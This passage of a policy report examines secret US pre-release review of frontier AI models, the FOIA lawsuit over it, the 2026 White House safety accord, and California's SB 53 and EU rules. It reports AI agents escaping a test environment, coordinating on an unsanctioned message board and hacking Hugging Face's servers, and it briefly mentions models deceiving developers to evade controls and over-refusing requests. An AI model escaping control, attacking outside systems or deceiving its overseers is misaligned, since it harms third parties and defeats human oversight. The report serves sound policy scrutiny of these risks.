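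The speech requirement is a bigger obstacle. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in a separate opinion in *Vullo* that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, and that the plaintiff also has to show how it harmed protected speech. People use models to write, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that a court order making OpenAI cut off a ChatGPT user would raise a First Amendment issue. But GPT-5.6's would-be users could still write with OpenAI's older models. More importantly, the officials' stated aim was to keep hacking skills from attackers, not to suppress opinions.

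Lakier reads *Vullo* as stopping officials from using informal power to get around the First Amendment's limits on their formal power. The main objection to the GPT-5.6 request, however, is that officials asked for and got a restriction that no statute clearly let them order. If Congress could constitutionally require a licence for such a model, officials who request the same restriction get around Congress but not the First Amendment, so *Vullo* offers no remedy.

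The claim would be much stronger if judges treated releasing a model as publishing. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the precedent behind *Vullo*, a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered objectionable. The commission had no power to ban them, but the Court found that its thinly veiled threats of prosecution had created an informal system of censorship. A government that approves a publisher's readers one by one would face a similar objection. No court has decided whether that reasoning applies to releasing a model.

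*Vullo* would fit best if officials used their influence over a release to change a model's political answers. In 2025 a state official pressed AI companies over what their chatbots said about President Trump, and two First Amendment experts quoted in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* said *Vullo* gave the companies a strong legal position. There is no evidence that anyone made such a demand about GPT-5.6, but the public would have trouble finding out because OpenAI has not disclosed its "many changes". The Supreme Court said in *Vullo* that voters are an "especially poor check" on threats officials make in private.

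Lakier therefore argues that courts need help from disclosure rules. Civil liberties groups have drafted a law that would make federal officials publish their requests to social media companies about users' speech and the reasons for them. A 2023 Republican bill would have barred most such requests. It made an exception for national security but required officials who used it to explain why to several congressional committees. A similar rule for AI models would have allowed the GPT-5.6 request while giving Congress a written account of who made it and why.

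## The dispute over keeping the review framework secret

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records, and the agency must hand them over unless an exemption applies. A non-profit group requested the review framework under the act in August 2026. Five senators and 28 organisations have also pressed the administration to explain its rules. None of them had obtained the document by early November, but the lawsuit has made the government give more detailed reasons for secrecy than officials had given reporters.

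### Two letters to the administration

Complaints about secrecy began before officials had finished the framework. In early July, Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that technology companies and policy groups were worried about the secrecy, and that civilian and intelligence agencies seemed poorly coordinated.

On 3 August, the day the White House announced that the framework was complete, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and three other Democratic senators (2026) wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles. They accepted that real security concerns may have motivated the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, but argued that "even justifiable interventions can create broader harm" if nobody can see or predict how officials decide.

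The senators asked nine questions and gave the officials 30 days to answer. Some went further than the questions House members had put to Lutnick in June. The senators asked whether independent experts can help build the benchmark, how a company can rebut a finding and how soon officials will decide, and how officials record the changes they ask developers to make to a model. The last question matters for GPT-5.6 because neither OpenAI nor the government has published the "many changes" that OpenAI made to it.

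The senators wanted an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, so they were not asking officials to publish everything. The 30-day deadline passed in early September with the framework still unpublished.

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a Washington non-profit, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led 26 other organisations in a letter to President Trump. They argued that the government had "an unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure, though it might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts.

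The signatories came from both left and right (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They included the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They disagree on how much the government should regulate AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants enforceable federal rules, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another signatory, told Nolan that the administration was "concocting" a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The letter is good evidence that the objection to secrecy is widespread, but the signatories might not support the review even if they could read the rules.

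In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. American bank examiners publish their rules but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential. The comparison therefore supports publishing the framework, but not necessarily the results of individual reviews.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

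The records request came from Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns to keep American government from becoming more authoritarian. On 7 August it sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, BIS and the Treasury. It asked for the framework's full text, the participants' names and the programme's legal authority, along with similar records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July under the same executive order.

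ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed in court. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four offices in the federal district court in Washington. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order that would give the offices until 30 September to release the records or explain why they were withholding them.

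Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that an ordinary FOIA case would take too long. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so several would go through a review that nobody outside could examine before the case ended. Congress was also about to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from legal liability when they share information about cyber threats. An official had acknowledged that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) adds that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

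By mid-September the Office of Science and Technology Policy had released 132 pages, almost completely blacked out. Protect Democracy shared them with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Kratsios's involvement was no surprise, because the executive order directed officials to consult the president's science and technology adviser.

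Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October ONCD answered for all four offices. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages, and it withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld records that ONCD had to provide.

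| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review framework, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; the 2015 cybersecurity act; legal privilege |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Legal privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 cybersecurity act; confidential business information |

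The index describes the 28 messages as identifying trusted partners "cleared" for access to a covered model before release. The first dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6. A White House official later told Axios that releases need no permission and that the government grants none. If the index is accurate, officials did approve at least some of the organisations that got early access. The last message dates from two weeks after the public release of GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that officials were already clearing partners for another model.

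The government cited the draft executive order as its record on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It apparently found no separate legal opinion on either. That supports Protect Democracy's complaint that officials have identified no statute authorising the framework, although a truly voluntary programme may not need one.

The national-security exemption protects only properly classified information. In August, a White House official did not dispute that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it since, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The document may also contain a classified passage, such as one about the threshold. But FOIA requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from exempt material, so one such passage would not justify withholding all seven pages, though ONCD says it cannot separate anything.

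The other grounds are also open to challenge. The 2015 act shields information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, so it fits a developer's report of a software flaw better than a procedure that officials wrote. Legal privilege protects advice and drafts, so it may well cover the May document, but it is harder to claim for a finished framework that officials have reviewed with outside companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, said that ONCD and the other agencies "do not have executive privilege", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). A judge may disagree, because the government claims a privilege for presidential communications and ONCD is part of the president's executive office. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November.

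### The case for publishing it

**Developers need to read the rules.** Protect Democracy argues that if the framework is secret, companies "cannot know what is asked of them". This affects a limited number of companies, because the programme is voluntary, reportedly covers only the most advanced closed models, and gives its details to participants, according to Axios. The problem is most serious for a developer about to reach the frontier for the first time.

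Officials could help that developer without publishing the framework by sharing it in confidence with any company that asks. But a company that had promised confidentiality could not publicly show that officials had broken their own rules.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories argue that a framework shared only with the biggest companies could entrench them and let them shape regulation in their favour. Officials consulted the largest developers and, Gold reports, generally left out smaller and open-source companies.

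It is harder to show that this has hurt the smaller companies, because the briefed companies are also the ones whose launches the review may delay, and open-weight models are reportedly exempt. But The Daily Signal reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. If it does, the large companies will have had months to adapt to rules that their smaller competitors have never seen. Secrecy also makes it harder for a start-up to tell investors when it can begin selling a new model.

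**Outsiders cannot detect favouritism or retaliation.** In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy accuses the administration of using its regulatory power to pit companies against one another. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. Officials could also secretly demand changes to a model's outputs before allowing its release.

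These examples are hypothetical, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the lack of evidence is not very reassuring when the relevant records are secret. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, such records exposed weaknesses in the case for the supply-chain designation.

Officials could apply good rules unfairly, so publishing the framework would not be enough to expose favouritism. Outsiders would need to compare the criteria with the organisations that officials accepted and rejected as trusted partners. The 28 withheld messages would therefore be more useful for this purpose than the framework, though they may list only the accepted organisations.

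**Outside experts cannot correct bad tests.** Protect Democracy illustrates this with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, two evaluation groups it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. The two groups described how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and some 700 had joined the attack.

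Researchers now working to prevent another such incident do not know whether the government's review tests for this behaviour. The executive order defines covered models by how well they can hack, which is different from whether they will hack without instructions. If officials published the list of risks they test for, researchers could tell them what was missing.

However, a list of risks would not show whether the tests were any good. Experts would have to see the tests to find design flaws, but publishing them would let developers train models to pass them. Officials could instead let a few independent experts examine the tests in confidence. The senators asked whether experts would have such a role.

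The senators argue that companies and foreign governments cannot plan if Washington may suddenly cut off American models, and will turn to Chinese ones instead. They report that the share price of one Chinese laboratory, which they did not name, roughly doubled after the Commerce directive, but the rise could have had other causes, such as a new model. They also note that the company that OpenAI's models attacked had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused too many requests. That is evidence that overcautious safeguards can drive customers away, but the senators do not show that government secrecy caused the refusals.

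Publishing the framework would solve only part of this problem. The Commerce directive disrupted customers' work because it removed models they were already using, whereas the framework concerns models that most customers don't have yet. Lutnick could have issued the directive even if the framework had been public. Publication would be more useful to allies, who could learn whether they qualify as trusted partners and how long they might have to wait if they don't.

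The coalition argues that lawmakers need the framework while they write their own rules for frontier AI. Officials could show it to congressional committees in private, but members could not then ask outside experts what was wrong with it. Waiting is also risky, because developers and agencies will build their routines around the framework, and Congress may then find it easier to write the framework into law than to start again. A declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed in the lawsuit quotes a warning that a review run at the White House's discretion could become the lasting way of governing frontier AI.

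### The case for secrecy

In August officials gave little explanation beyond telling Axios that they need not broadcast a document just because it is unclassified. According to The Daily Signal, defenders of the secrecy cited national security and noted that the document was still evolving. ONCD went further in its October letter, writing that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", Bot Mutiny reports. It did not publicly explain what the damage would be, but several explanations are plausible.

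**Developers could train for a published test.** They could aim just below the threshold, and a hostile government could use the published tasks as a guide to building a model that is good at hacking. These are strong reasons to keep the benchmark secret, and some critics accept them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there "may be good reasons to classify the benchmark", but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

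The risk of gaming does not explain why officials would brief the largest developers and keep the framework from everyone else. Those developers have the most to gain from training for the test. If the framework contains anything they could train for, officials have already revealed it to them. If it doesn't, publishing it would not make the test easier to game.

**The threshold could reveal what the government knows about vulnerabilities.** The NSA may have learned through its spying about flaws that software makers have not fixed. Suppose a model met the threshold if it could break into a particular kind of industrial control system. If the threshold were published, attackers would learn that officials consider such an attack possible and perhaps which equipment to study. Officials have not publicly given this reason, but it would be consistent with ONCD's claim of grave damage.

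This is a better reason than the risk of gaming for withholding the exact threshold even from developers. But it does not justify hiding how the review works. In 2017, the White House published the rules for deciding which software flaws the government discloses, without publishing the flaws themselves.

**Companies need to protect their secrets.** Developers may be less willing to hand over an unreleased model if details of it could become public. ONCD says the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies gave it for national security purposes. Competitors could use those lists to find customers, and attackers could use them to look for an organisation with access to a powerful model but weaker security than the developer's.

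The concern about customer lists is reasonable, but some customers don't mind publicity. Anthropic named the launch partners for Project Glasswing when it announced the programme, so officials could at least ask partners whether they object to being named. Protecting customers' confidentiality also doesn't justify hiding the criteria for choosing them, because those criteria are the government's own.

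**The rules have to change quickly.** A new model may have abilities that nobody thought to test for when the framework was written. Officials might hesitate to change a published procedure if every change brought criticism or accusations of favouring one company. They may also worry that a court would hold them to the published text, although the executive order says it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

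Officials could deal with most of this by publishing dated versions and saying that they may depart from the text in an emergency. They would not have to hold a slow public comment process before each revision. Frequent changes also make secrecy more harmful to companies outside the programme, because a leaked copy or press description may be out of date.

### What these reasons would keep secret

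The table shows how these reasons apply to the parts one would expect in a review framework and to related records. Nobody outside the process knows whether the seven-page document contains all of those parts.

| Part | Reason for secrecy | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Developers could train for them; some may describe working attacks | The kinds of risk the tests cover |
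| Exact threshold | Developers could aim just below it; it may reveal known weaknesses | A general description of the models covered |
| Flaws found during a review | Attackers could use them before anyone repairs them | A summary after the repair |
| Details of an unreleased model | They may be trade secrets | That a review took place, once the model is public |
| Names of trusted partners | They may reveal a developer's customers or attract attackers | The number of partners, and names where they agree |
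| Criteria for choosing partners | None of the reasons applies | The full criteria |
| Officials in charge, steps and time limits | None, except for the names of some intelligence staff | The responsible offices and the full procedure |
| Consequences of a bad result, and how to object | None of the reasons applies | The full rules |
| Legal authority | Privilege protects lawyers' advice | The laws that officials rely on |

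The critics would accept much of this secrecy. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold, the coalition conceded that officials might withhold some portions, and the senators offered to receive sensitive answers in a classified annex. They mainly disagree with the administration about the procedure, the criteria for choosing partners and the legal authority. Whether to release partners' names is harder to settle, because Protect Democracy wants them and the government has a plausible reason to protect at least some.

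ONCD's claim that it cannot release any part of the framework is hard to assess from outside. A seven-page document is unlikely to contain a full set of hacking tests, so much of it is probably procedure. But the procedure might be so closely tied to the threshold that redacting the threshold would leave little to read. FOIA allows a judge to examine withheld records in private, so the court could check ONCD's claim without making the framework public.

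## The White House safety accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, while officials were still withholding the review framework, President Trump posted the full text of another AI document on Truth Social. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, consists of a page of safety promises and a page of signatures. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord gives officials no power to delay a model, examine it before release or choose its users.

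### Four promises and six companies

The accord followed reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the accord's wording to these reports. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

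Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. Each company promised to set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways";
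- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that any problems get fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors and a board committee.

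The promises go further than the review framework in two ways. The companies agreed to monitor models during training, whereas the government's review reportedly happens when a model is nearly ready for release. This monitoring partly addresses Helen Toner's concern about what can go wrong before release. The accord also makes no exception for open-weight models, which the review framework reportedly does not cover.

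The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), they accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but said they would take the steps whether or not the law required them.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Later announcements list SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

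Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable companies that did not sign. Both had joined the White House commitments of 2023, and Amazon's researchers had found the flaw that led to the Commerce directive. Although Microsoft did not sign, its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called in December for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which goes well beyond the accord. No Chinese developer signed, so the promises do not cover open-weight models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

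### What "morally binding" meant

President Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". He seems to have meant that the companies would hold themselves to their word. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying that the executives "understand that they have to self-police". Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

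He also called the accord "almost like a constitution". Courts can enforce a constitution, but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump announced no way to enforce the accord.

Trump gave a practical reason for leaving the work to the companies: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." That argument is weak because CAISI, an office in his own administration, already tests frontier models, and the accord itself depends on outside auditors being able to examine the companies' systems.

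He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers and has brought cases over broken privacy promises. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it might therefore face a legal claim, even though the accord creates none. But the commission would first have to discover that the company had not complied, which would be difficult if the audits stay private.

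### The task force and its deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump spoke of choosing about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton has experience with audits because he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises financial reporting by public companies.

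The vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Michael wrote the Pentagon memorandum that called Anthropic a "hostile party". Bessent took part in the June meetings that ended with the Commerce directive.

The accord gives the task force no powers, but some of its members have other ways to put pressure on a company. A developer that missed a deadline might worry about its next government review or Pentagon contract. Such pressure would be informal, like the request to limit GPT-5.6, and just as hard for outsiders to see.

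The September text gave no dates for its promises. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which the White House published on X that evening. The table lists these dates beside the original promises.

| Promise in September | Date agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Whether the minimum will be the same at every company |
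| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | What happens if executives reject its findings |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | What the auditor will examine, when it will finish and who will see the results |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether it will have an audit to consider by then |

The roadmaps are to cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to have" the board committee meet by the end of January. This commitment is softer than the others because a company could miss the date without breaking its promise.

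Four weeks is a short time to choose an auditor and build a safety team from nothing. A company that already has both can comply much more easily, and Rugaber and colleagues observe that the signatories were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. Meeting the December deadlines may therefore show little about whether the accord has changed their behaviour.

### What the companies did not promise

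The signatories face no stated penalty for ignoring the accord, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. They promised to fix problems but not to hold back a model if an auditor finds a serious one, so a company could release the model first and repair it later. Ee and O'Brien criticised the 2023 commitments for a similar gap between testing a model and deciding whether to release it.

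The accord also does not define a sufficient audit. One auditor might read a company's written policies and interview a few managers, while another might spend two months trying to make an unreleased model break out of its test environment, with full access to the company's records. Both could report that the controls were "operating as intended", so a reader would need to know what each had done to judge the finding. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

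"Independent" has no definition either. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset its client. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but there the law requires independence, regulators set the standards and public companies must publish the auditor's opinion. Ro Khanna, a House Democrat, welcomed the idea of outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

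As Stan notes, audits have no completion deadline. This weakens the January deadline in particular. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December and its board committee meets a month later, the directors will probably have to judge compliance from what the company's own staff tell them.

The signatories wrote that the four layers of controls would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they did not promise to publish any results. Although outsiders can see whether a company announces a roadmap, they may never learn whether it has adopted the minimum standards or what its auditor found. Publishing results need not expose dangerous details. METR and Redwood Research, for example, published their analysis of the Hugging Face break-in.

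### Whether self-policing is enough

David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including better ways to make models safe. A detailed rule written in 2026 could tie developers to tests that are out of date within months.

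Supporters can also argue that the accord was faster than legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". While Congress was deadlocked, the accord at least got rival companies to accept outside scrutiny in principle. There was also some evidence that companies would restrain themselves, since OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing.

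Zuckerberg and Amodei, two of the signatories, called the accord "a start". Amodei added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Some critics doubt that voluntary pledges can work while companies are racing each other. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in that race will reduce the harm. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questions putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the public cannot be sure that the companies share its interests. He warns that as models improve, incidents like the recent break-ins will have greater consequences.

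Sacks answers that security laws would punish companies that neglect the problem. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The prospect of a large penalty can make a company careful in advance, but a penalty is a poor remedy for irreversible harm.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. OpenAI already had employees who saw a danger, so creating another internal team would not have been enough. The board committee could help, because it would let such employees raise concerns without going through the executives. But the directors would have to be willing to overrule management, possibly just before a profitable launch, and the accord's main weakness is that it gives outsiders no way to check whether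 they did.

### The record of the 2023 commitments

Of the accord's six signatories, only xAI had not joined the 2023 commitments. Nvidia had signed that September, after the first group.

Early assessments were mixed. A year after the first promises, the article *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year* quoted Robyn Patterson, a Biden spokesperson, who was grateful for "the progress leading companies have made". By then, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for discussing AI safety. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that without a comprehensive federal law, the country could at most demand that companies follow through.

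Jennifer Wang and colleagues measured compliance more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored the public disclosures of the 16 companies that had signed by then, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

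The researchers could score only what companies had made public, so some of the 11 companies that scored zero may have good security that they prefer not to describe. The scores don't show which of them protected their weights as promised and which did nothing.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by adding deadlines and a role for company boards. But unless the companies choose to publish their auditors' findings, anyone who tries to score the accord in 2027 will run into the same problem as Wang and her colleagues. The scores will measure how much each company discloses, which may be quite different from how safe its models are.

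## Published rules in California, the European Union and China

The companies that signed the accord can keep their auditors' findings private. California law already requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments. The European Union and China have also published rules for AI models, and officials there can keep a model from the public.

| | California | European Union | China |
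|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | SB 53 | The AI Act and a procedural regulation of July 2026 | The Interim Measures of 2023 and a technical standard |
| Power over a release | None | Officials can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A public service has to wait for officials to accept its filing |
| Office in charge | Attorney General, who can sue for penalties | European Commission | Cyberspace Administration of China |
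| What brings a developer under the rules | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation | Offering a service that could influence public opinion |
| Independent review | State courts decide on penalties | EU courts can annul a decision | Courts offer little practical protection |

### What California makes developers publish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold President Biden used in 2023. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier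 developer" and has many more duties.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company:

- decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and reduces that risk;
- weighs those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft;
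- responds to serious incidents.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. Each company sets its own danger thresholds within that definition, so the law makes developers disclose their standards but doesn't tell them how strict to be. A company can loosen its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

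With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without publishing its safety test results.

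California lets developers black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The White House withheld all seven pages of its review framework. Under a rule like California's, officials would have had to justify each deletion and publish the rest.

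### Incidents that California does not count

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Normally every three months, large developers also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries partly meet Helen Toner's call for regular checks inside companies.

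California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, so the public will see little of them, according to the full text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report on incidents, but with anonymised and combined information. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments, but amendments removed that duty, according to a California Legislature analysis.

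The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers:

1. theft of or tampering with a model's weights, if someone is hurt or killed;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
3. loss of control of a model, if someone is hurt or killed;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

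OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 without injuring anyone or causing close to $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, called this a mistake. The fourth category might have applied if investigators had found that the models deceived OpenAI, but a developer would have to make that judgement about its own model. A law meant to give early warning should cover an attack that happened to do little damage, because the next one may do more.

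### Penalties without a power to stop a release

The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or that makes a false or misleading statement about its compliance. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so they face no fine under it for ignoring their duties under the law.

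No state official gains the power to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. A developer could publish a report describing a catastrophic risk and release the model the same day. The Attorney General could seek a penalty if the developer had promised in its framework to hold back such a model, but there might be no violation if the framework left the decision to the company's executives. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to keep the ability to shut their models down promptly and to pay for yearly outside audits.

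The legislature chose to collect evidence before deciding on stronger rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend that choice in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is putting the law into practice. They argue that acting early can lock in bad policies, while waiting leaves people exposed. During the law's first year, they write, some hypothetical risks became documented ones, as models exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases. They call SB 53 a "critical first step", but conclude that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

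The study's title fits the law only in part. Under SB 53, officials trust companies to choose their safety practices, but the text gives them no right to test a model or inspect a developer's records on their own initiative. They depend on what companies publish and report, on whistleblowers and on lawsuits. The law protects employees who work on serious safety risks and report a danger or a violation, but amendments removed protection for contractors. The study's contributors know the subject well, but several have since moved to organisations that the law regulates or puts in charge. One now works for the Office of Emergency Services, another for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group for OpenAI.

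California may soon require more verification. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether to require independent checks, auditors placed inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. Their recommendations were due on 16 November. Moses points out that existing laws create a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and a future register of AI auditors, but do not require any developer to be audited. All of this could lose its force if Congress passes one of the bills that would displace state law.

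The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act with California's law and a newer one in Illinois, all of which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban.

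### Which models the European Union treats as a systemic risk

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk, using criteria in an annex to the Act, such as how many businesses use the model. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation.

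A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and if the Commission rejects the argument, the developer can ask for a reassessment six months later. The United States has published nothing comparable about its classified threshold. Computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, but a developer can measure computation and dispute a mistake.

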